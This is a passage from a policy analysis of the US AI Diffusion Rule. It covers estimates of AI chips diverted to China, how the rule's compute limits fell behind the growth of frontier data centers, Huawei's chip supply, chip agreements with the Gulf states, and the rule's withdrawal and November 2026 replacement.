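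Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, made a third estimate, for 2024 and 2025. The table shows all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
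| Both years | Zakaria: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Grunewald and Fist's 103,000 H100-equivalents correspond to their 140,000 chips, many of which were older and weaker than an H100. Epoch AI's 663,000 H100-equivalents over the two years correspond to about 466,000 chips, because it assumed that many were newer and stronger than an H100. Headlines often give only one of these units. For example, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of over 450,000 chips for the same two years and compares it to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

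The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its dealer-based method from the same CNAS work.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, well within the range of the other estimates for a single route. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips.

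C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the real volume. This supports the view that a large share of the chips goes undiscovered, but it isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

### What this does to a forecast for Tier 3

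The effect on a forecast for Tier 3 is large, because China probably has most of the group's advanced chips. Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations as about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of around 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's range for diverted chips gives:

| Assumption about diversion | China's total, H100-equivalents | Diverted share |
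|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median, 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| Upper bound, 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

A forecaster who ignores diversion starts too low for China in every row. If she starts from 1.2 million chips and correctly predicts that China's stock will double in a year, she will forecast 2.4 million, which is less than China already had at the start if the upper bound is right. Widening the forecast equally in both directions wouldn't fix this, because leaving out diverted chips can only lower China's total. The same omission makes another country's total too high, since a chip that left Malaysia unrecorded may still count as Malaysian. For a country with a small stock, the percentage error could be larger than China's.

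The trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, but it did not assume the increase would continue. Prosecutors had disrupted several large operations, and the United States had loosened some controls, at least on paper, which could reduce the incentive to smuggle. Better enforcement could also reduce diversion while making it appear to rise, because investigators would find more cases.

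Even legally exported chips can be hard to assign to a country. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so this stockpile is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all diverted chips. A forecaster would include these chips in a count of those shipped toward China but not in a count of those running in mainland data centers.

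None of these totals include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they rented 10% of the 9 million H100-equivalents on the commercial market, they could use another 900,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion. There is no good evidence for 10% or any other figure, so forecasts of the computing power that Chinese developers can use are even less certain than forecasts of the number of chips in China. These sources give almost no numbers for the other Tier 3 countries.

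### The monitoring that never started

BIS lost several sources of information when it decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. License applications would have shown who was ordering large quantities of chips in countries such as Poland and Malaysia, where buyers had not needed a license before. BIS also gave up notices of small orders and the reports and inspections it had required of validated end users.

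The Megaspeed case shows how these reports could have helped. The suspicion arose because the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The gap of about 50,000 might have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company of this size would have needed licenses or validated end user status. As a validated end user, it would have had to account for every chip, so BIS could have compared its imports with its inventories every six months.

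BIS's data would still have been incomplete. Most of the reporting would have begun in mid-2025 at the earliest, after many of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate had left. Companies diverting chips would also have had a strong incentive to file false reports. Outside researchers would have gained only the dashboard's figures for licensed chips.

Some monitoring now comes from Malaysia, which began requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips in 2025, under American pressure. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one result, but the shipment's value is less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found in the trade records for 2024 and 2025. The permits record chips leaving Malaysia but do not show how many remain there or who uses them. In November 2026, BIS introduced license requirements for chips going to Malaysia,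 Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The license applications will provide some of the information that BIS gave up in 2025.

Tavenner reports that US policymakers are also increasingly interested in technical ways to check where a chip is. BIS could use such checks to learn that a chip had left Malaysia, rather than having to trust the owner's report, but the checks would not reveal that a developer in China was renting it.

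## The rule's assumptions about the future, and what happened

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed its chip limits through the end of 2027, so it had to make assumptions about how AI would develop until then. The four most important were that frontier training would need ever larger clusters, that the limits would stay well below the frontier, that no other supplier could fill the gap if American chips became scarce, and that companies and governments would accept American conditions to get the chips.

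By December 2026, the assumptions about clusters and rival suppliers had held up well. The limits had also stayed below the frontier, but the frontier had moved away from them faster than BIS planned. Because BIS never enforced the rule, no buyer had to decide whether to accept its conditions, and nobody can say whether buyers would have. It also means that later events can show whether BIS was right about the size of data centers or Huawei's output, but not how the caps would have affected either.

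### Ever larger clusters

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the research organization RAND, Heim (2025) described computing power as the lever the United States was using to shape the spread of AI. This approach works only if developers cannot do without computing power. The think tank IAPS argued in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that they could not, because computing power was a bottleneck for every major AI company, both for training new models and for running them. Anthropic argued in a 2025 submission that America's dominance in AI depended on keeping its advantage in computing power. Anthropic had a stake in the matter, since developers of closed models had a business interest in holding back foreign challengers, as Rhodium Group pointed out.

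DeepSeek's efficient R1 model gave doubters an argument within a week of the rule's announcement. Rhodium Group did not think R1 made large clusters unnecessary, but it thought investors might refuse to pay for the next, larger one if competitors could soon give away models as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

AI companies kept paying for larger data centers. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since late 2024. In January 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 it was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to the same company, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, an elevenfold increase in about a year and a half, and its cost at $35.8 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites each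 held the record in between, so the growth does not depend on one unusually ambitious company.

The figure for Colossus 2 is better supported than most such estimates. Epoch AI usually infers a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, but here it could also use the chip counts in SpaceX's stock-market filing: 110,000 GB200s, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s.

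A training run may use only part of a large data center, however. Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceX's AI division all use Colossus 2, and developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a dataset of estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing power among these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that, if current trends held, the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

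There is strong evidence that leading companies wanted ever larger clusters and could pay for them, but weaker evidence that frontier training required them. This distinction matters little for the rule, because a Tier 2 company with 50,000 H100s would have been competing against developers with many times more, whatever the minimum for frontier training was.

### How far the limits fell behind

BIS set the limits for national validated end users a year behind its forecast of frontier clusters, so moving each limit back a year roughly recovers that forecast. For example, the limit of 270,000 H100s for the end of 2026 implies that BIS expected a frontier cluster of about that size at the end of 2025. The table compares these implied forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of the largest data center, all in H100-equivalents. The last column gives the default country allocation of 50,000 as a share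 of the largest site.

| Date | Frontier cluster implied by the limits | Largest data center | Country allocation as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| March 2025 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| June 2025 | 170,000 | 300,000 | 17% |
| September 2025 | 220,000 | 300,000 | 17% |
| December 2025 | 270,000 | 470,000 | 11% |
| August 2026 | 320,000 | 1,112,000 | 4.5% |

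BIS was right about the starting point, but a year later the largest site was 1.7 times as large as BIS's limits implied, and by August 2026 it was 3.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because BIS forecast the size of training clusters, while Epoch AI measures whole sites that several companies may share. But even a third of Colossus 2 would be larger than 320,000 H100-equivalents.

The gap is even wider in TPP, which gives the newest chips more weight than Epoch AI's measure does. Colossus 2 has the TPP of roughly 1.5 million H100s, and the country allocation is about 3% of that.

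At least one early analysis overstated how generous the limits were. Harithas wrote that the limit for a national validated end user at the end of 2025, 100,000 H100s, was three times the capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had already matched that limit in September 2024, with 100,000 H100s. By the time the limit would have applied, the largest site had more than four times as many.

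The limits stayed below the frontier, as BIS wanted, but the delay would have grown longer than BIS planned. Rhodium Group had correctly warned that fixed caps risked becoming obsolete as AI developed. The first site with more than 320,000 H100-equivalents was running by October 2025. A national validated end user that reached its limit at the start of 2027 would have been about 15 months behind, close to the delay BIS had planned. But the limit was fixed for all of 2027, so by December the company would have been 26 months behind, more than twice the planned delay.

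The caps would have restricted the use of AI less than its training. According to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If a Tier 2 country had shared in this improvement, its fixed allocation would have supported more agent work each year for users such as banks and hospitals, even as it became less adequate for training a frontier model.

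### Demand in Tier 2

Limits far below the frontier could still be high enough for most countries. Harithas described this as a common defense of the rule, which held that the limits would affect only a handful of countries because most AI data centers were already in the United States and its partner countries.

Epoch AI's list of large data centers includes four in countries that BIS had placed in Tier 2. Their growth gives some idea of demand without caps (in H100-equivalents):

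| Site | Country | Estimated capacity | Projected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 34,000 at the end of 2024; 280,000 in January 2026 | 490,000 in October 2026 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 40,000 in May 2025; 84,000 in April 2026 | None listed |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 in April 2026 | 470,000 in September 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | None in November 2025 | 250,000 in December 2026; 2 million in January 2028 |

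In January 2026, the Malaysian site alone had more than five times the default country allocation and more than twice the 120,000 that a single national validated end user could have held by then. Several owners might each have stayed within their own limits, and Epoch AI does not list who owns the chips. But Harithas reported that DayOne was leasing much of its new capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. If ByteDance owned the chips, BIS would have presumptively refused the licenses.

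The rule's defenders were therefore right that few countries had plans on this scale, but the limits mattered a great deal to those that did, as Harithas had argued. He expected Malaysia to lose most, followed by India, where the businessman Mukesh Ambani had announced a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers was proposing a 4.75-gigawatt campus. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws a little under 1 gigawatt. These announcements are weak evidence of demand because many projects never get funded, though the Malaysian site did.

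BIS also wanted most of the world's computing power to stay in the United States, and the import data show that this happened without the rule.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

Critics thought the rule might drive customers to China. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the roughly 150 countries in the middle tier would not accept a permanent shortage, and would develop supply chains beyond the reach of US law and build stronger technology ties with China. Rhodium Group reported that Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, worried about an opening for Huawei. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said the rule "would only weaken America's global competitiveness".

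The argument against this worry was that Huawei would have nothing to sell them. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. According to Rhodium Group, American policy was based on the expectation that Chinese customers would buy everything SMIC could produce. Harithas, otherwise a critic of the rule, accepted the argument for the short term. He put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and noted that of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Ascend chips.

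Rhodium Group was less sure that the shortage would last. It cited a report that SMIC had raised the usable share of the Ascend chips it made from 20% to 40% in a year, and noted that Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the machines in Chinese factories. Huawei was already building data centers abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, although none had the hardware for AI. A jump in Chinese spending on foreign data centers would signal that Huawei had chips to spare.

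So far the skeptics about Huawei have been right. Epoch AI compares its production with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026, estimated | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026, estimated | 880,000 | 23 million |

Estimates put Huawei's computing power for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the high end. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

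The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies make little of it, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign HBM in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

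These estimates partly reflect export controls that were in force. The United States and its partners had restricted the sale of HBM and chipmaking machines to China before January 2025, and these restrictions did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had therefore helped to cause Huawei's continuing chip shortage, and was not simply lucky that it lasted.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates the difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval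 of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 (3% to 13% across the interval).

Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, though perhaps not the largest. Cottier and Bye name two other sites that may match or slightly exceed it, and Epoch AI's list from mid-2026 includes an Alibaba site with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. All of them are much smaller than the leading American sites.

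A lack of electricity is not holding Horinger back. Rhodium Group calculated that China had been adding more than 400 terawatt-hours of surplus generation a year, compared with 90 in the United States. But Horinger gets only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. By then the largest data center in the world may have 3.7 million.

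Huawei's plans to sell abroad changed quickly in September 2026. On 17 September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company had paused its international launch. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also said that Huawei was keeping its chips mainly for the Chinese market and planned hardly any exports.

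According to the same Hungarian report, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Those sales would be weak evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia would choose, because US controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that even Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

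Even if China had wanted to supply Tier 2 for political reasons, it could not have supplied the whole tier. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would have replaced the default allocations of only about 17 countries, while leaving nothing for Chinese companies. A tenth of that output would have covered fewer than two countries, so China could have fully supplied one or two favored countries and still kept most of the chips for its own companies.

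The evidence doesn't show how much demand for Huawei chips enforced caps would have created, because buyers in most Tier 2 countries could still order Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026 and had little reason to look elsewhere. Under enforced caps, some would probably have offered Huawei higher prices. That might have redirected some chips from Chinese customers, but it would not have produced more HBM. BIS had to be right about supply, and its assumption about supply held through 2026.

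The assumption may not hold forever. Brookings wrote about how the rule would look in a decade, and Harithas thought state money might close much of the gap in the medium to long term. American policy could weaken the assumption sooner, even if Huawei made no extra chips. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. But it also warns that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, Chinese companies might be able to build data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

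### Accepting American conditions

BIS offered companies and governments more chips in return for security measures, reports, inspections and assurances. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the aim as setting the export and security terms for the market that would produce the most powerful AI systems. The United States could set such terms only if buyers wanted the chips enough to accept them.

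There were good reasons to think other countries would depend on American technology. Rhodium Group argued that most governments considered AI urgent and could not wait for a domestic chip industry. Even France's plan for €109 billion of private investment in AI would rely on American chips and cloud companies. Harithas added that data center developers borrow heavily and count on customers arriving soon after construction. An owner in Malaysia who waited months for approval as a national validated end user would be paying interest on empty racks, and would probably lease the space to an American cloud company that already had universal status. Once customers had built their software around that company's services, moving to Huawei would be slow and expensive.

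Harithas nevertheless doubted that acceptance would last. He expected Tier 2 governments to comply in public but gradually reduce their dependence on the United States, perhaps by jointly developing their own, less advanced chips, models and services. Rhodium Group thought some of them might bring competition cases against a system that favored American companies. US cloud companies also objected to the cost of compliance and the limits on their expansion.

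None of these predictions was really tested, but some later events suggest that governments accept conditions. Malaysia introduced its chip permits under US pressure, and Gulf governments negotiated separate agreements with Washington.

But the Gulf governments were bargaining for much more than the rule had offered. Epoch AI expects the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the local company G42, to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The rule would have allowed G42 up to 320,000 in the country as a national validated end user. A government that accepts inspections and reports in exchange for one of the world's largest data centers might refuse the same terms for a sixth of the chips. Companies in smaller countries would also have had little power to negotiate the published conditions.

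These agreements are good evidence that access to American chips gives Washington bargaining power, which Huawei's shortage helps explain, but they aren't evidence that dozens of countries would have accepted one standard set of terms.

### Buying before the deadline

Buyers had a strong reason to hurry in the four months between the rule's publication and its compliance date, because a company in Malaysia could still import as many advanced chips as it could afford.

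An earlier American control had shown how companies use such a delay. The press reported on planned restrictions on HBM six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory, according to Rhodium Group. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stock, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could support about 430,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

Malaysia's imports of graphics processors fit the same pattern. Monthly imports from January to April 2025 were about four times the 2024 average, and some of the increase may have come from buyers rushing to beat the deadline. But Malaysia was already building data centers rapidly, and Harithas expected their capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. A sharp fall in imports after May would have been better evidence of a rush, but these figures stop in April.

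Epoch AI also lists Oracle's site in Indonesia at 40,000 H100-equivalents on 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to begin complying with the rule. Epoch AI often dates its entries by the satellite image or announcement it used, so the match may be a coincidence. Either way, Oracle had installed the equivalent of 80% of Indonesia's default allocation by the time the limits were due to take effect.

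Buyers also had to guess whether the deadline would matter. Shortly before it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the Trump administration had signaled it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, but had reportedly not made a final decision. A company that expected the repeal could wait to order, though it still had reason to order early if it feared a stricter replacement.

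Harithas predicted that data centers planned for Malaysia would move to Tier 1 countries, above all Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity and experienced builders. At least one large Malaysian project stayed: the Nusajaya site grew eightfold between the end of 2024 and January 2026. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because moving a project takes longer than placing an order, and the rule gave companies no reason to leave after May 2025. Smaller projects may also have moved to Australia that spring without appearing in a list of the world's largest data centers.

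## Why the rule was withdrawn and what took its place

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, it negotiated chip sales with Gulf governments, started a program to promote exports of American AI, and allowed companies to apply to make sales to China that earlier policy would have blocked. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule and published a general set of controls in its place in November 2026.

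### The case for withdrawal

BIS argued in May 2025 that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Chipmakers and cloud companies also expected to lose sales.

The claim about innovation is the weakest of these. The rule did not limit how many chips a company could use inside the United States, and it set no country cap for the 18 partners. It would have affected a developer training models in Texas mainly when the developer sent weights abroad or rented computing power to foreign customers.

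Complying with the rule was a real burden, especially for cloud companies. A universal validated end user had to keep a running count of its computing power worldwide, file two sets of inventory reports a year and meet 19 paragraphs of conditions. Much of the paperwork also concerned buyers who posed little risk of passing chips to China. For example, a supplier shipping 50 chips to a Portuguese university needed a signed statement. BIS could have fixed this by exempting more small orders while keeping the limits on large ones.

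BIS also objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Complaints from Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission support this objection, which was hard to answer because BIS had never explained how it chose each country's tier. But those governments were asking for a better tier, and adding them to the list of partners would have satisfied most of them and left the rest of the rule intact.

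Malaysia's imports give a rough sense of the sales at stake. In the first four months of 2025, the country imported graphics processors worth about five times its default allocation for three years, though some were probably on their way to other countries. The rule would not have blocked all of the excess, because American cloud companies could also have brought in chips under their own authorizations. Nvidia was also selling everything it could make, and in November 2025 it reported that its chips for cloud companies had sold out. While that lasted, Nvidia would have sold any chips barred from Malaysia to buyers in places like Texas or Japan, so the caps would have changed who got the chips more than how many it sold. Lost sales would have become a serious cost once supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei had been able to offer chips.

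### The case for keeping or tightening the rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged the administration on 30 April 2025 to keep the rule and strengthen parts of it. It proposed letting Tier 2 countries get more chips if they had secure data centers and an agreement with Washington. It also proposed lowering the size limit for orders that don't need a license, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many orders just under the limit. Finally, it wanted Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement.

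The first proposal would have loosened the rule and addressed part of the diplomatic complaint, while the second would have tightened it. A buyer could acquire up to about 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $40 million, without prior review by BIS. Nvidia replied that stories about smuggled chips were tall tales.

Later evidence of smuggling supports Anthropic's general point but gives less support to its proposal on small orders. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the chips in the known allegations, and both involve large companies moving large volumes. A lower limit on small orders would not have affected either case. It might have mattered later, since smugglers who could no longer place large orders would have had a reason to try small ones. Anthropic's enforcement proposal looks better in hindsight, because investigators, not new license requirements, uncovered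 the biggest cases.

There was also a case for keeping the rule until a replacement was ready. BIS had no substitute in May 2025, and withdrawing the rule first meant losing license applications and inventories that could have shown where large numbers of chips were going. But keeping it would have required companies to spend money on compliance systems for a rule the administration had already decided to remove. Briefly postponing the deadline would have avoided that cost only if BIS had written the next rule quickly, which it did not do.

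### What the May 2025 announcement changed

The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) that the Commerce Department had initiated a rescission of the rule. This was more exact than Nextgov/FCW's report that the department had rescinded it, because BIS had made the rule by publishing it in the Federal Register and had to repeal it the same way. In a press release, BIS could only promise not to punish violations.

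The difference was small for exporters at first. In June 2025, a supplier could ship 5,000 H100s to Poland without a license because BIS would not act on the violation, even though the regulations still required one. The control on model weights also remained in the regulations but was not enforced. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain.

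Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS released on the same day. The first warned chip exporters and cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a customer would train AI models for a Chinese company and the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The second described warning signs of diversion, such as a buyer with no history in the business. The third concerned advanced Chinese chips. BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but three days later it updated the press release to remove the words "anywhere in the world".

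The first document came closest to replacing part of the rule. It covered remote use of chips, which BIS had otherwise not regulated, but whether it applied depended on what the customer wanted the model for. A cloud company can count the chips it rents to a Chinese customer much more easily than it can find out whether the military will end up using a model. BIS switched to a measure of quantity 18 months later.

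### Agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump visited the Gulf the week of the announcement. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, 18,000 GB300s at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

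In return, according to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The promise to finance data centers does not prevent chip smuggling. Like the clean-energy terms that the Biden administration had wanted in its own agreements, it shows that Washington was also using chips to bargain for other things.

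The first large approvals for the two local companies were much smaller. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent in other chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The table compares these numbers with the limits the AI Diffusion Rule would have set, assuming that all the chips are GB300s at about 60,000 TPP each.

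| Quantity | Million TPP | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Default country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Approved for G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 2,100 | 133,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
| G42's reported share, each year | 6,000 | 379,000 |
| UAE's reported total, each year | 30,000 | 1.9 million |

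Each company's approval was about a third larger than the rule's limit for a national validated end user at that date, but the rule would have allowed the same number of chips by the second quarter of 2026. The actual licenses were therefore fairly close to what the Biden administration had planned for a company it trusted. The reported agreement was much larger, and G42's share for a single year would have exceeded the rule's limit for 2027.

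Both countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so these approvals did not depend on what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. The agreements set limits by negotiation, whereas the rule would have let any qualified company look up its limit in a table. Negotiation suited governments with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest, and Kenya had no comparable offer to make. However, once BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement, companies in Kenya and most other Tier 2 countries could buy chips without any agreement.

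### A program to promote exports

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package for a foreign market, including chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to and the help they want from the government. The groups the department selects can get priority for federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support, but they still have to comply with export controls.

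The department gave the program to the International Trade Administration, which had handled export licensing until the Reagan administration moved that work out of the agency. Export promotion and licensing remained formally separate, but promotion now had the President's clear support, while BIS had no general policy for the countries in between.

The program also conflicted with the text BIS had left in the regulations. For example, a package for Brazil might include a copy of a leading closed model running in a Brazilian company's data center. Under the model-weight control, BIS would presumptively have refused a license for that copy. The conflict had no practical effect because BIS was not enforcing the control, but a cautious company could not be sure this would last.

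### Chips for China

Until January 2026, applications to export advanced AI chips to China or Macau faced a presumption of denial. BIS then eased this policy for certain chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for them, with no presumption either way.

The policy covered chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200 qualified, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200, at 36,000 TPP, did not. The limits therefore let China apply for the best chips of the previous generation, while the current generation stayed under a presumption of denial.

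An applicant had to show that the sales would not cause a shortage for American customers. The total TPP of a chip going to China could not exceed half the total that the company had shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a third-party laboratory to check the technical capabilities of every shipment before it left the United States. The buyer had to screen its customers so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely. The applicant had to list remote users that were based in, or had owners in, China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

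Had the 2025 rule been in force, a Portuguese company would have faced a fixed national quota, while Chinese companies could apply for H200s in proportion to American sales under the new policy, a surprising result for anyone who had read the rule as a ranking of countries. But BIS would have presumed approval for the Portuguese company within the quota, whereas it could refuse any Chinese application. The new policy also had little immediate effect on the number of chips running in China, because Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports.

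### The dispute over Chinese-owned firms abroad

In spring 2026, exporters asked whether BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also covered an older license requirement. Since 2023, the headquarters test had required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, where it became part of the new system.

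The 2023 text would clearly have required a license to sell Blackwell chips to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. But by June 2025 the Diffusion Rule had replaced that text, and a seller with such an order could point out that BIS had promised not to enforce the new rule.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had always applied to any buyer whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer itself was located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. It also calls the gap 18 months long, but BIS had announced its non-enforcement policy only a little over 12 months before that answer.

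BIS had the better legal argument. A press release can't remove a requirement from the regulations, and nothing in the May 2025 announcement suggested that BIS wanted to make it easier for Chinese companies to buy chips. But it would have been hard to punish a seller that had relied on BIS's broad promise. BIS could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to the announcement saying which parts of the rule it would continue to enforce.

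### The rule of 19 November 2026

The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (91 FR 74970), came out during a scandal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive of Nvidia days earlier, and that US policymakers were scrutinizing an associate of his at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing but probably not its contents, since the law firm Wiley described the rule as long-awaited, and *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that BIS did not name Megaspeed as its cause.

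BIS issued it as an interim final rule, like its predecessor, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS did not present itself as the author. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

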